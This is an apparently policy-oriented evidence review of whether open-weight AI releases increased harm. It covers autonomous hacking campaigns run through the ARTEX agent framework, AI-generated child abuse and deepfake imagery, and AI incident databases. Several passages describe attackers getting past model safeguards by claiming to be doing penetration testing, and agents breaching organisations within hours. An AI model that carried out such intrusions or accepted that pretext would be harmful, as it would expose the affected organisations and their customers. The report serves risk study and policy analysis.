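The ConnectWise attack had a much wider reach. ConnectWise sells software that other companies use to manage their computers. A group aligned with the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX to compromise one of ConnectWise's cloud applications. The FBI says this exposed more than 2,250 customers' accounts. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the group targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them. In several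 cases, this took less than three hours from the start of the attack.

The developer said that ARTEX was for authorised testing and withdrew it the day after CrowdStrike published its report. By then other people had made copies, which the withdrawal did not remove, just as withdrawing a model's weights does not remove copies already downloaded. The FBI says a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, also remained available. On 12 November, TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* described attackers using a modified copy, AntiFox, to steal credentials for Amazon's cloud service.

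The largest documented espionage campaign began nine days after the withdrawal. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's account of Vapor Panda, a China-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside the networks of nine. A success rate this low, below 5 per cent, matters less when one operator can attack about 18 organisations a day than when a team studies each target by hand.

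### How much attacks rose

As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The report is a useful baseline because it predates the alarm over ARTEX.

Two months later, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They attributed the rise to attack frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on somebody else's servers. The NCSC named ARTEX as the main framework, listed five others, and said none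 of the weaknesses being exploited were new.

The NCSC has no product to sell and sees incidents across the whole economy, so its judgement is among the best evidence that the rise was real. It called the rise "marked" but gave no figure. The available figures come from other sources, and each measures something slightly different.

By the end of October, the security company Wiz had linked nine incidents, mostly at companies that provide tools for AI developers. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that companies disclosed twenty more related incidents in the next three weeks, and that requests to Wiz's incident-response team tripled. Wiz sells protection against such attacks. Companies may also have been quicker to disclose attacks or call for help once ARTEX was in the news.

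Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly eight times the earlier daily rate. Companies have to report a breach whether or not they suspect AI, so this count depends less than the other figures on investigators recognising that an AI agent was involved.

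The eightfold rise in reports can't be read as an eightfold rise in attacks, because if hackers break into one supplier, each of its customers may file a report. A comparison between spring and October also doesn't show whether the increase began in June, before GLM-5.3 and ARTEX existed, or at the end of September. Nippon.com suggests that AI played a part in many of the breaches, but the total includes an unknown number in which it did not.

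Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, counted 1,465 hosts whose ARTEX control panel anyone could reach over the internet (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). A week later, the FBI put Censys's count at over 1,600 in its alert. The real number of installations is probably much higher because many are behind firewalls. But some belong to legitimate testers, and one attacker can run several, so the count doesn't show how many attackers there were.

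On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift, and so agreed with the NCSC that no single tool was responsible for the rise. The warning gives no attack rate to compare with earlier months.

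ARTEX also made AI-assisted attacks easier to recognise. Its agents often put "artex" or "pentest" in the names they use, so a victim can identify the tool from ordinary logs. If attackers used tools without such labels in the spring, investigators may have recorded their attacks as normal hacking. Easier recognition probably exaggerates the growth in attacks identified as AI-assisted, but it can't explain the growth in total breach reports in Japan.

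Some of the rise had also started earlier. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* tracks seven incidents from late July onwards, including a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government that month. In about four days, AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public, so the attack did not use them.

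Together, the figures make it very likely that there was a real increase in AI-assisted attacks, beginning around the end of September and continuing until at least late November. They don't show how large it was. An interrupted time series would need monthly counts of the same kind of attack, made in the same way, from before July until December, and nobody appears to have published them.

### Which models the attackers used

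The FBI's alert says that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It says this was because they were capable enough, were fairly cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing.

Vehent reports that the attackers mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash in the Korean attacks, with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. This is the clearest reported use of GLM-5.3 in a serious attack, and it came within about five weeks of the weights' release, so attackers evidently adopt new models quickly. But if GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits nearly as well as Mythos had caused the rise, the attackers should have used it for more than supporting a cheaper model.

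A supporting model can matter more than its share of the work suggests. An operator might use a cheap model for thousands of routine requests and a better one for the few steps where the cheap model fails. Without logs showing which model performed the decisive steps, it is unclear how much GLM-5.3 contributed to the Korean breaches. Its contribution seems more likely to have been trivial than essential, because the flaws were simple.

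*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that hand more and more decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said that many use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and rely on the surrounding software to make up for the models' limits. In one attack, a hacker gave an AI agent the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked for a way in. The agent found and exploited a database flaw within 90 minutes.

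Attackers also used closed models. AsiaOne reports that the Korean suspect used Claude Code as well as ARTEX, and *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) says that Claude helped with the breaches. The title of Vehent's article, which describes attackers as "ramping up without frontier models", is therefore too strong for its main case.

The FBI's sample may not represent attackers in general. Chinese speakers were early users of ARTEX, whose developer is Chinese, and they had reason to choose Chinese models because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. The sample also leaves out attackers who used other frameworks. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike and the Russian security company Kaspersky found Chinese-linked hackers using one called CyberStrikeAI, and McCarthy and Ramati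 list several more frameworks.

### Where the models ran

Attackers who used DeepSeek's own paid service did not need the published weights, though many accounts of the autumn include them as users of open weights. The time-window argument therefore depends on how many attackers ran the model where DeepSeek couldn't see what they were doing.

| Campaign | Models reported | How the attacker reached them |
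|---|---|---|
| Korean financial institutions | DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, Claude | Claude through Anthropic's tool; the others unknown |
| ConnectWise | Not named by the FBI or Vehent | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda | Mainly DeepSeek, plus another commercial model | Unknown, possibly a paid service |
| 1,200 websites from 25 September | DeepSeek and Claude Code | Hosted services |
| Theft of access keys, reported by Amazon | Not named | Hosted services, using stolen keys |

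The entry for the 1,200 websites is based on how the hacker paid. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek and Claude Code. This suggests the hacker used hosted services, which charge by the token, because people who run a model themselves pay for computers and electricity instead. The DeepSeek tokens could have come from DeepSeek itself or from another company hosting its weights, and only the second source would have depended on open release.

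The only evidence of how Vapor Panda accessed DeepSeek is weak, because it rests on one word. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says that the group used "DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". "Another" implies that CrowdStrike regarded DeepSeek as a commercial model too, which fits use through a paid service better than use on a private server.

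According to Greig, Amazon described an operation in which attackers stole access keys for AI models, used them to run their agents, and had the agents look for more keys. A stolen key works only on a service that someone else runs. Ordinary users also had AI access stolen in October, when a hacker broke into accounts on the coding platform OpenCode. Forlini reports that some people lost as much as $1,700.

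There is some evidence that attackers host models themselves. Vehent cites a finding by Google Threat Intelligence Group that a China-linked group had installed open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, so the models ran on the victims' computers. However, nobody has tied that group to ARTEX. Vehent argues that open weights leave no account to suspend and no company to alert. This is true of attackers who self-host, but Vehent doesn't show how many of the autumn's attackers did.

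Censys's scan can't settle the matter either, because an exposed control panel only shows where somebody installed ARTEX, and the model usually runs on a different computer. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to outside model providers, which suggests that attackers use hosted services, but they can also connect it to a model on their own server.

The share of attackers who self-hosted is therefore unknown. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Amazon and Censys have each published on ARTEX, but none appears to have published a count of self-hosted and hosted use. In principle, this should be easy to count. Users have to configure ARTEX with the model's address, so the configuration files that investigators recover should show whether that address belonged to DeepSeek, another host or a private machine.

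The missing number largely determines how much blame open weights deserve. Let s be the share of the additional attacks that ran on published weights outside the developer's own service, and d the share of those attackers who would have carried out an equally harmful attack with some other model. The share of the rise that depended on open weights is then:

s × (1 − d)

Open weights account for 10 per cent of the rise if s is 20 per cent and half of those attackers had a good substitute, and for 60 per cent if s is 80 per cent and only a quarter had one. The published evidence does not rule out either figure. The hosted cases in the table make the highest values of s less likely, but a few campaigns are a poor basis for an estimate, particularly because attackers who self-host are harder to catch.

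### Framework or weights?

The ARTEX framework and GLM-5.3's weights came out about a month apart. No good monthly count of attacks exists, and even a good one could hardly separate their effects. The order of events helps a little, because the FBI knows of malicious use of ARTEX in August, and GLM-5.3's weights were public only for the last few days of that month. Some attackers were therefore probably using ARTEX successfully enough to be noticed before they could have downloaded GLM-5.3.

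Separating the effect of ARTEX from that of open weights in general is harder because each may have made the other more dangerous. The following monthly attack counts are invented to show the problem.

| | Without ARTEX | With ARTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models only | 100 | 120 |
| Closed models and cheap open-weight models | 105 | 150 |

In this example, open weights add 5 attacks a month without ARTEX and 30 with it. ARTEX adds 20 attacks a month if attackers have only closed models and 45 if they also have open weights. Attacks rose by 50 in total, but 30 and 45 add up to 75 because the 25 attacks that needed both are counted twice. There is therefore no single correct answer to what percentage of the increase each caused.

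Real attackers have only ever been in the bottom row. Capable open-weight models were available before ARTEX came out, so comparing spring with autumn mostly measures what ARTEX added to them, which is the step from 105 to 150 in the example. The comparison can't show how many attacks there would have been if ARTEX had come out when only closed models were available. Autumn 2026 is therefore a better natural experiment on attack frameworks than on open weights. That conclusion would be weaker if DeepSeek v4.1-flash was released late, because the cheap model would then be new as well.

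One earlier case fits the view that the framework mattered. In May, the hacker whom Unit 42 investigated connected a DeepSeek model to a general-purpose agent program, and all the automated attacks failed. By October, attackers using DeepSeek models with ARTEX were breaking into banks. The targets were different, and the model versions probably were too, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

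There are also reasons to think that ARTEX itself was replaceable. The NCSC says that "different tools come and go", and McCarthy and Ramati describe developers constantly copying and reworking one another's frameworks. ARTEX alone has hundreds of modified copies. Without ARTEX, another framework might have spread a few weeks or months later, because both closed and open-weight models had become good enough at using software and writing code for such frameworks to work.

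Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes this point to Forlini. She attributes the growth in autonomous attacks mainly to AI models getting better at coding and at using other software. She adds that attackers can use open-weight models of similar ability, which may be harder to set up but cost less.

### Price and weak safeguards

Trent reports that in one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, AI agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens for planning alone. That would cost $140 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, or $7,000 at $5 per million. An attacker who expects most targets to resist can afford to plan intrusions into 200 organisations at the lower price, for a total of $28,000, but would hesitate to spend $1.4 million to do the same at the higher price.

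The campaign against 1,200 websites cost even less, at around $4 per attempt. It breached about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, at a cost of about $50 each. At that price, an attacker has little reason to choose targets carefully, which would explain why many of the autumn's victims had little in common apart from a basic security mistake.

Price and open weights overlap as explanations. When a developer publishes weights, other companies can host the same model and undercut the developer, which keeps the developer's own price down. DeepSeek's own price may therefore be low because its weights are public. But developers also sell small closed models cheaply, and DeepSeek might have charged a low price without releasing the weights. Nobody has estimated how much of the discount comes from open release.

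Attackers using stolen keys pay no more for an expensive model than for a cheap one, so if most had used stolen keys, they would presumably have chosen the strongest models they could reach. The dominance of DeepSeek Flash suggests that many were spending their own money or wanted a model that wouldn't refuse, which is the third reason on the FBI's list.

The third reason has less to do with open weights than it may seem. Anyone can train the refusals out of published weights, but the attackers apparently didn't need to, because claiming to be doing penetration testing was enough. DeepSeek could have trained the model to accept that claim less readily, and it could watch for ARTEX on its own service and close the accounts. If most attackers were its customers, the weak point was DeepSeek's poor supervision of its service. Stricter supervision would then have stopped some attacks and driven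 other attackers to self-host, and the open weights would have made the difference only at that stage.

### What the rise means for the time-window argument

The best-supported explanation is that frameworks such as ARTEX made automated attacks easy and cheap models made them affordable on a large scale. This is close to the NCSC's own account, which lists "open models or illegal API resellers" as the two sources of cheap access. Because resellers also provided cheap access, some attackers already had a substitute for open weights. How much smaller the rise would have been if developers had kept weights private for longer depends on whether the frameworks or the cheap models contributed more to it.

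| Main cause of the rise | Effect of keeping weights private for longer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's weights | Would have prevented much of it | Weak |
| Weights of cheaper models | Would have reduced it, if the delay had covered models well below the frontier | Unknown without a count of self-hosting |
| Attack frameworks | Little, unless companies had blocked the frameworks on their services | Good for the timing |
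| Cheap, poorly supervised services | Little, because attackers could still have bought access | Good for the cases where payment is known |
| Frameworks and cheap models together | Would have reduced it by an unknown amount | Best overall |

The timing matches what proponents of the time-window argument predicted for GLM-5.3, but the method of attack does not. They had warned about models that find and exploit software flaws at an expert level. The attackers that autumn mostly used stolen passwords, careless cloud settings and applications that released records without checking who was requesting them. This looks more like the future Saxe described, in which an AI agent can make crime more productive without being brilliant at any one task.

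The dangerous level of capability was therefore lower than the one the warnings focused on. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to keep expert exploit-writing away from criminals for a few months, but that did nothing about models a tier or two below it. Sceptics can fairly say that the most publicised form of the time-window argument focused on the wrong threat. Open-weight models have still not been shown to be harmless, because several of the autumn's campaigns used them, and the proportion that needed the published weights might turn out to be large.

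Toner had foreseen that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. ARTEX comes close to being that technique. A lag calculated from the release dates of models would not have predicted it, since the relevant model may have been public for months before anybody built the software that made it useful to a novice. The harm from publishing weights can thus arrive long after the release, through a tool that didn't exist when the developer assessed the risk, and by then the developer can't take the weights back.

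The age of the weaknesses is the biggest problem for the preparation claim. The Korean banks had had about twenty years to fix the flaw in their systems, rather than four to seven months. An organisation that ignored a familiar problem for that long might well have ignored it for another six months. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that a CrowdStrike executive also blamed weak security for letting the hacker in.

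On a more hopeful interpretation, extra time would have helped because the remedies already existed. The NCSC says that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. Before September, a bank could leave a weak application alone for years because few attackers had the patience to find it. A clear warning that this was about to change might have led the bank to repair it sooner. The warnings that came in the summer were largely about flaws in widely used software, which suppliers fix by issuing patches. A bank could have installed every patch on time and still lost its customers' records, because the flaw was in a system that only the bank could repair.

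## Sexual abuse imagery after open image models were released

Sexual abuse imagery is a useful comparison with the autumn's cyberattacks, for which there were no good counts. Offenders have used image generators to make large amounts of it, the images themselves are evidence, and specialist organisations search for and count them. If the effect of an open release can be seen in statistics at all, it should be visible here.

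### The first year after Stable Diffusion

In 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a closed image generator, before Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August. OpenAI and Midjourney, another closed developer, filtered their training data and blocked certain requests. In *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse material, considered these measures highly effective against such material. Stability AI's terms also banned it, but the company could not enforce them when people ran Stable Diffusion offline.

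Researchers began detecting realistic AI-generated abuse material in early 2023, according to Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff reported in *Generative ML and CSAM* (June 2023) that offenders were making it with models and techniques from the open-source community. Their report drew on data from Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child abuse. In a sample of online communities dedicated to abuse, photorealistic AI images made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse files that members shared. That share had been rising since August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion was released.

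The share then levelled off at about 1 per cent, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), although the proportion of AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from 66 to 82.8 per cent. Looking only at AI images would have revealed a new kind of crime within months of the release, but it would probably have been too small to notice in a count of all abuse files.

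### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The foundation's first study covered one dark-web forum in September 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 to be criminal under British law. The foundation studied the same forum again for *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024) and found 3,512 criminal images, 18 per cent more. A few regular creators had posted much of the material in the first study, so one of them joining or leaving could have changed the count considerably.

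The foundation described the growth up to early 2024 as "gradual and not exponential". Its figures for 2025 support almost any description, depending on which one a reader picks:

| What the foundation counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal AI images and videos | About 7,040 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Reports containing realistic AI abuse material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| AI abuse videos | 13 | 3,443 | Up 26,385% |
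| AI still images, by subtraction | About 7,030 | 4,586 | Down about 35% |

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the video figures, and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the figures for reports. The 2024 total follows from the 14 per cent rise that the foundation announced in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

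The rise in videos is far too large to be a counting error, and it probably reflects better video generators. But it would be evidence about open weights only if investigators knew which generators had made the videos. The fall in still images is harder to interpret, because offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have searched in different places or missed more fakes. The foundation says analysts can sometimes recognise a fake only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened, so the number of fakes they detect could fall as generators improve, even if the real number rises.

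AI material is still a small part of the foundation's work. Its *Annual Report 2025* records 311,610 reports that contained or led to abuse material, so the 491 with realistic AI material make up about 0.16 per cent of them. The foundation cannot see what people keep offline or share over encrypted networks. Melissa Stroebel of Thorn told Fortune (2026) that any figure is "the tip of the iceberg", since it covers only what somebody has detected or reported.

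The newest figures come from Report Remove, a service run by the foundation and the helpline Childline that lets British children ask to have sexual images of themselves taken down. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says that 420 reports in the first half of 2026 involved images the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, which is about twice the earlier rate. These reports don't depend on where analysts search, but they include images faked with ordinary editing software, and part of the rise may be because more children have heard of the service.

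### Why investigators think offenders used open models

In 2023, the foundation found that forum users overwhelmingly agreed on running one particular open model at home to make such images. Users complained that online services blocked them, and considered those services a serious security risk. Thorn reported in late 2024 that models based on an early version of Stable Diffusion were still the most popular in these communities. In 2026, the foundation still called open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders".

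Some image files also contain data that identifies the model and software used to make them, though users can remove it. Stronger evidence comes from the small add-on files that offenders make by training an open model further on pictures of particular children, and then trade. The foundation found 202 of these files on one forum in December 2025, including some made to depict known abuse victims. Offenders could hardly make them without a model's weights, because a company would have to agree to do the training.

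Most of this evidence concerns people on dark-web forums, who care a great deal about anonymity. Some of those forums ban users for trying to make abuse images with cloud services such as xAI's image generator, Grok Imagine, because the company running the service could trace them. The forum users' preference for open models is weak evidence about the choices of a teenager who wants a fake picture of a classmate and doesn't think about being traced.

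In autumn 2022, Stability AI removed pornography from the training data for the next version of its image model. One forum user complained that this made sexual images of any kind much harder to produce. Offenders kept using the first public version, which strengthens the case against open weights. But the harm also depended on the training data. If that first version had been trained on filtered data, releasing it would probably have done less damage.

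### Models made to depict particular people

Adults, mostly women, are also victims. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted versions of open image models that people had trained further to depict a real person. It covered every model whose creator had tagged it "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Not all of the people depicted were celebrities, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

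The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more widely used variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open image model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Variants meant to depict identifiable people made up 29 per cent of the Flux variants and 7 per cent of the Stable Diffusion variants.

The first "Celebrity" model appeared in November 2022, when Civitai opened, so there are no earlier data for judging the effect of Stable Diffusion. Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is a better test because there are 21 months of records from before its release. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. By then, 44 per cent of new Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people.

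Hawkins and colleagues did not estimate how many models people would have uploaded without Flux. Uploads were already growing, and some creators may have remade their old Stable Diffusion models for Flux, which would raise the count without adding victims. But the jump came in the month you would expect if Flux had caused it, and every Flux variant depended on Flux's weights. This evidence links harm to a dated release more directly than any of the cyberattack figures do.

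Even so, these figures measure the means of doing harm rather than the harm done. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, and nobody knows how many images people made with the downloaded models or how many of those were sexual. Creators had tagged 14.5 per cent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid tags that revealed a sexual purpose.

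The study also suggests that hosting sites have more control than one might expect, given that published weights can't be recalled. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic images of children on Civitai, which had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse material. Civitai enforced its rule on children but allowed thousands of models of adult women with no record of their consent.

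### What the American figures count

The steepest published rise is in reports to the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The number of reports rose about 22-fold from 2024 to 2025, but this does not establish that the number of AI-generated abuse images rose by the same factor.

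Companies mark a report as AI-related by ticking a single box labelled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that they tick it for several different reasons. A company may have found an AI-generated image, a user asking for one in text, a user uploading a real abuse image to an AI tool, or a real abuse image in the data it was about to train a model on. NCMEC later published a breakdown for 2025:

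| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users putting an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
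| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | Over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to classify | Over 133,000 |

Amazon's scans therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the total, but hardly any of those reports concerned abuse material of any kind. Amazon had deliberately set its software to flag doubtful matches. When its staff reviewed the 1,098,047 reports, they confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6 per cent as false alarms.

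The figures had misled people for months before this came out. In July 2025, The New York Times cited 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports. Pfefferkorn notes that a press release for a US Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

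Reports from companies other than Amazon did rise between 2024 and 2025, by a factor of five to eleven. The range is wide because rounding puts their 2025 total anywhere from 330,000 to 400,000, and because it is unclear how many of the 30,759 reports Amazon's AI division filed in 2024 were among that year's 67,000. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that 182,000 reports involved people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse material, but about four-fifths of these are in the table's "without a text prompt" row.

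Reports can also rise because the rules change. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) says that companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025 because a new law made reporting compulsory. No such law explains the AI figures, but companies have been adding AI tools to their services and learning to monitor them, which would also increase reports.

These totals, like AI companies' threat-intelligence reports, can miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Someone who generates images this way appears in the totals only after uploading them.

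NCMEC's own labelling is more useful, because its staff examine the files. Between 2023 and 2025, they classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged only about 11,000. These files can include images from open models, but a three-year total doesn't show when the growth happened.

### Abuse through hosted services

Closed services also caused serious harm when a company ran one with weak safeguards. At the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in AI, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised pictures. The image generator was closed, so they did this without access to its weights. xAI restricted the feature after an international outcry, but the pictures had already spread.

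xAI was also among twelve companies that NCMEC criticised over their 2025 reports, more than half of which lacked the information needed to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC says that xAI's reports improved in early 2026. An operator's ability to watch its users protects children only if it looks for abuse and passes on enough detail for the police to act.

"Nudify" services, which produce a fake nude from a photograph of someone clothed, reach people who would never set up a model at home. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that in South Korea in 2024, users of Telegram groups circulated thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Over 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. Some nudify services may run on open models that their operators downloaded, and these services might not exist if the weights had been kept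 private. Other services may not use open models, and a victim's report rarely shows which kind of model made the image.

### How strong the case for cause is

The evidence that open weights increased this harm is strong for the first two years. A closed generator was already available in 2022, but investigators began to notice realistic abuse images only after Stability AI published its weights, within months of the release. Offenders said they were using the open model, and they traded add-ons that needed its weights. The main closed services refused such requests, so offenders had no equally good substitute. In the earlier formula, s × (1 − d), s is high because almost all of the forum material was made with published weights, and d is low because few of the people who made it could have done the same elsewhere.

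*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) likewise calls the arrival of open-source diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion, "a significant step-change". It notes that people had already misused face-swapping tools. Its judgement is not fully independent of the 2023 findings, because Portnoff worked on both.

The statistics offer only limited support for this conclusion. NCMEC began tracking AI reports in January 2023, and the foundation saw its first AI abuse images that spring, so neither has earlier data that would show whether a trend changed after Stable Diffusion's release. The conclusion still holds because photorealistic abuse images made from text descriptions barely existed before then, so the increase is clear without estimating an earlier trend.

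The number of images the release added in the long run is much less certain. If Stability AI had kept the weights private, another developer might have published a similar model some months later, in which case the release made the harm start sooner. Even that would support the time-window argument. By 2026, people who cared little about anonymity could also use nudify services or, briefly, Grok, so open weights probably made less difference to them than in 2023.

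Some offenders say AI images do no harm because they replace pictures of real abuse. The foundation knows of no evidence that such images reduce offending, and many of the models were trained on pictures of real victims. NCMEC has identified more than 275 child victims of AI-generated material. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

### Why the comparison carries over only partly to language models

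A sexual image of a real person is harmful as soon as someone shares it, and often before, and the user needs little skill to make one. A language model's output usually causes harm only if a further step succeeds, such as an exploit getting past a company's defences or a fraudulent email fooling its reader. Each further step gives defenders a chance to stop the crime, so publishing a language model's weights could add a lot of capability and still produce little harm.

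Closed image services blocked most abuse at first, whereas criminals were already getting help from closed language models before open ones caught up. The early open image generators were also easier to run than the strongest open-weight language models, because they took up a couple of gigabytes and worked on a home computer.

Preparation is likely to matter more for cyberattacks than for image abuse, because a company can repair its software but a child has no way to make a photograph unusable. Protection from image abuse depends largely on hosting sites, detection tools and the law, and the law was slow to change. The British government announced in February 2025 that it would criminalise AI models made to generate child abuse images. The bill was still before Parliament in March 2026, more than three and a half years after Stable Diffusion's release. At that pace, a few more months to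 prepare would have made little difference to the law.

Offenders were still using an image model from 2022 two years later because it was good enough for what they wanted, much as the attackers who used ARTEX mostly settled for a cheap DeepSeek model.

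## Incident databases and crime statistics

The organisations that count abuse imagery examine the files directly. For most other harms done with AI, the only long-running counts come from databases of news stories and from crime statistics, which rarely record whether AI was used. Both go back far enough to cover the releases of Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

### How a news story becomes an entry

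Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, which dates from 2020. Human editors then decide whether AI was involved enough for the event to count. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) says this process produces better records than automatic collection but is slower and favours English-language media and prominent cases. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

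The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated alternative, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards groups that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. Another model, o3-mini, writes a summary and compares the event with the ten most similar existing entries to check whether it is already recorded.

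According to Stanford HAI, the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326, or about 11 a day. The OECD gives two daily rates on one page, around 10 and an average of 30, and only the lower one fits these totals.

MIT's AI Risk Repository also publishes incident figures, but it collects no incidents of its own. It uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

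### Entries before and after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so 2024 and 2025 almost exactly match the years before and after the release. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, entries would have risen from 233 in 2024 to about 350 in 2025, and the actual figure was 362.

An excess of 12 is far too small to distinguish from chance, which could put the count about 60 above or below the forecast even if the growth rate were known exactly and every entry were independent. The growth rate is also a guess. At 40 per cent the excess would be 36, and at 60 per cent there would be a shortfall of 11. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss were also released in the year after R1, so the comparison could not have isolated R1's effect.

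A bigger problem is that the count depends on what the editors choose to research. They added 109 entries between February and April 2026 and 148 between May and July, a rise of 36 per cent. Atherton (2026), the database's editor, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating such figures as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because reports of fake election videos led Atherton to search back through the local press. Leaving them out reduces the rise to 22 per cent. Even that comparison is unreliable, because Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan media in the earlier period.

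Many entries also describe old events. Of the first 122 in the May to July batch, only 41 describe events from those three months, and one describes an event from 2020. Researchers should therefore sort entries by event date, but recent months will then show too few events until editors add the rest. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing. The AI Incident Database publishes a chart of how long events take to be reported, which could help researchers estimate how many are still missing.

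The OECD's monitor picks up events within days, but the OECD replaced its older machine-learning techniques with a new method in November 2024 and has been relabelling the earlier entries to match. November 2024 falls in the six months after the release of Llama 3.1 405B, in the six months before R1, and at the start of the six months before Qwen3. Until the relabelling is complete, the change of method could raise or lower the incident count in any of these comparisons.

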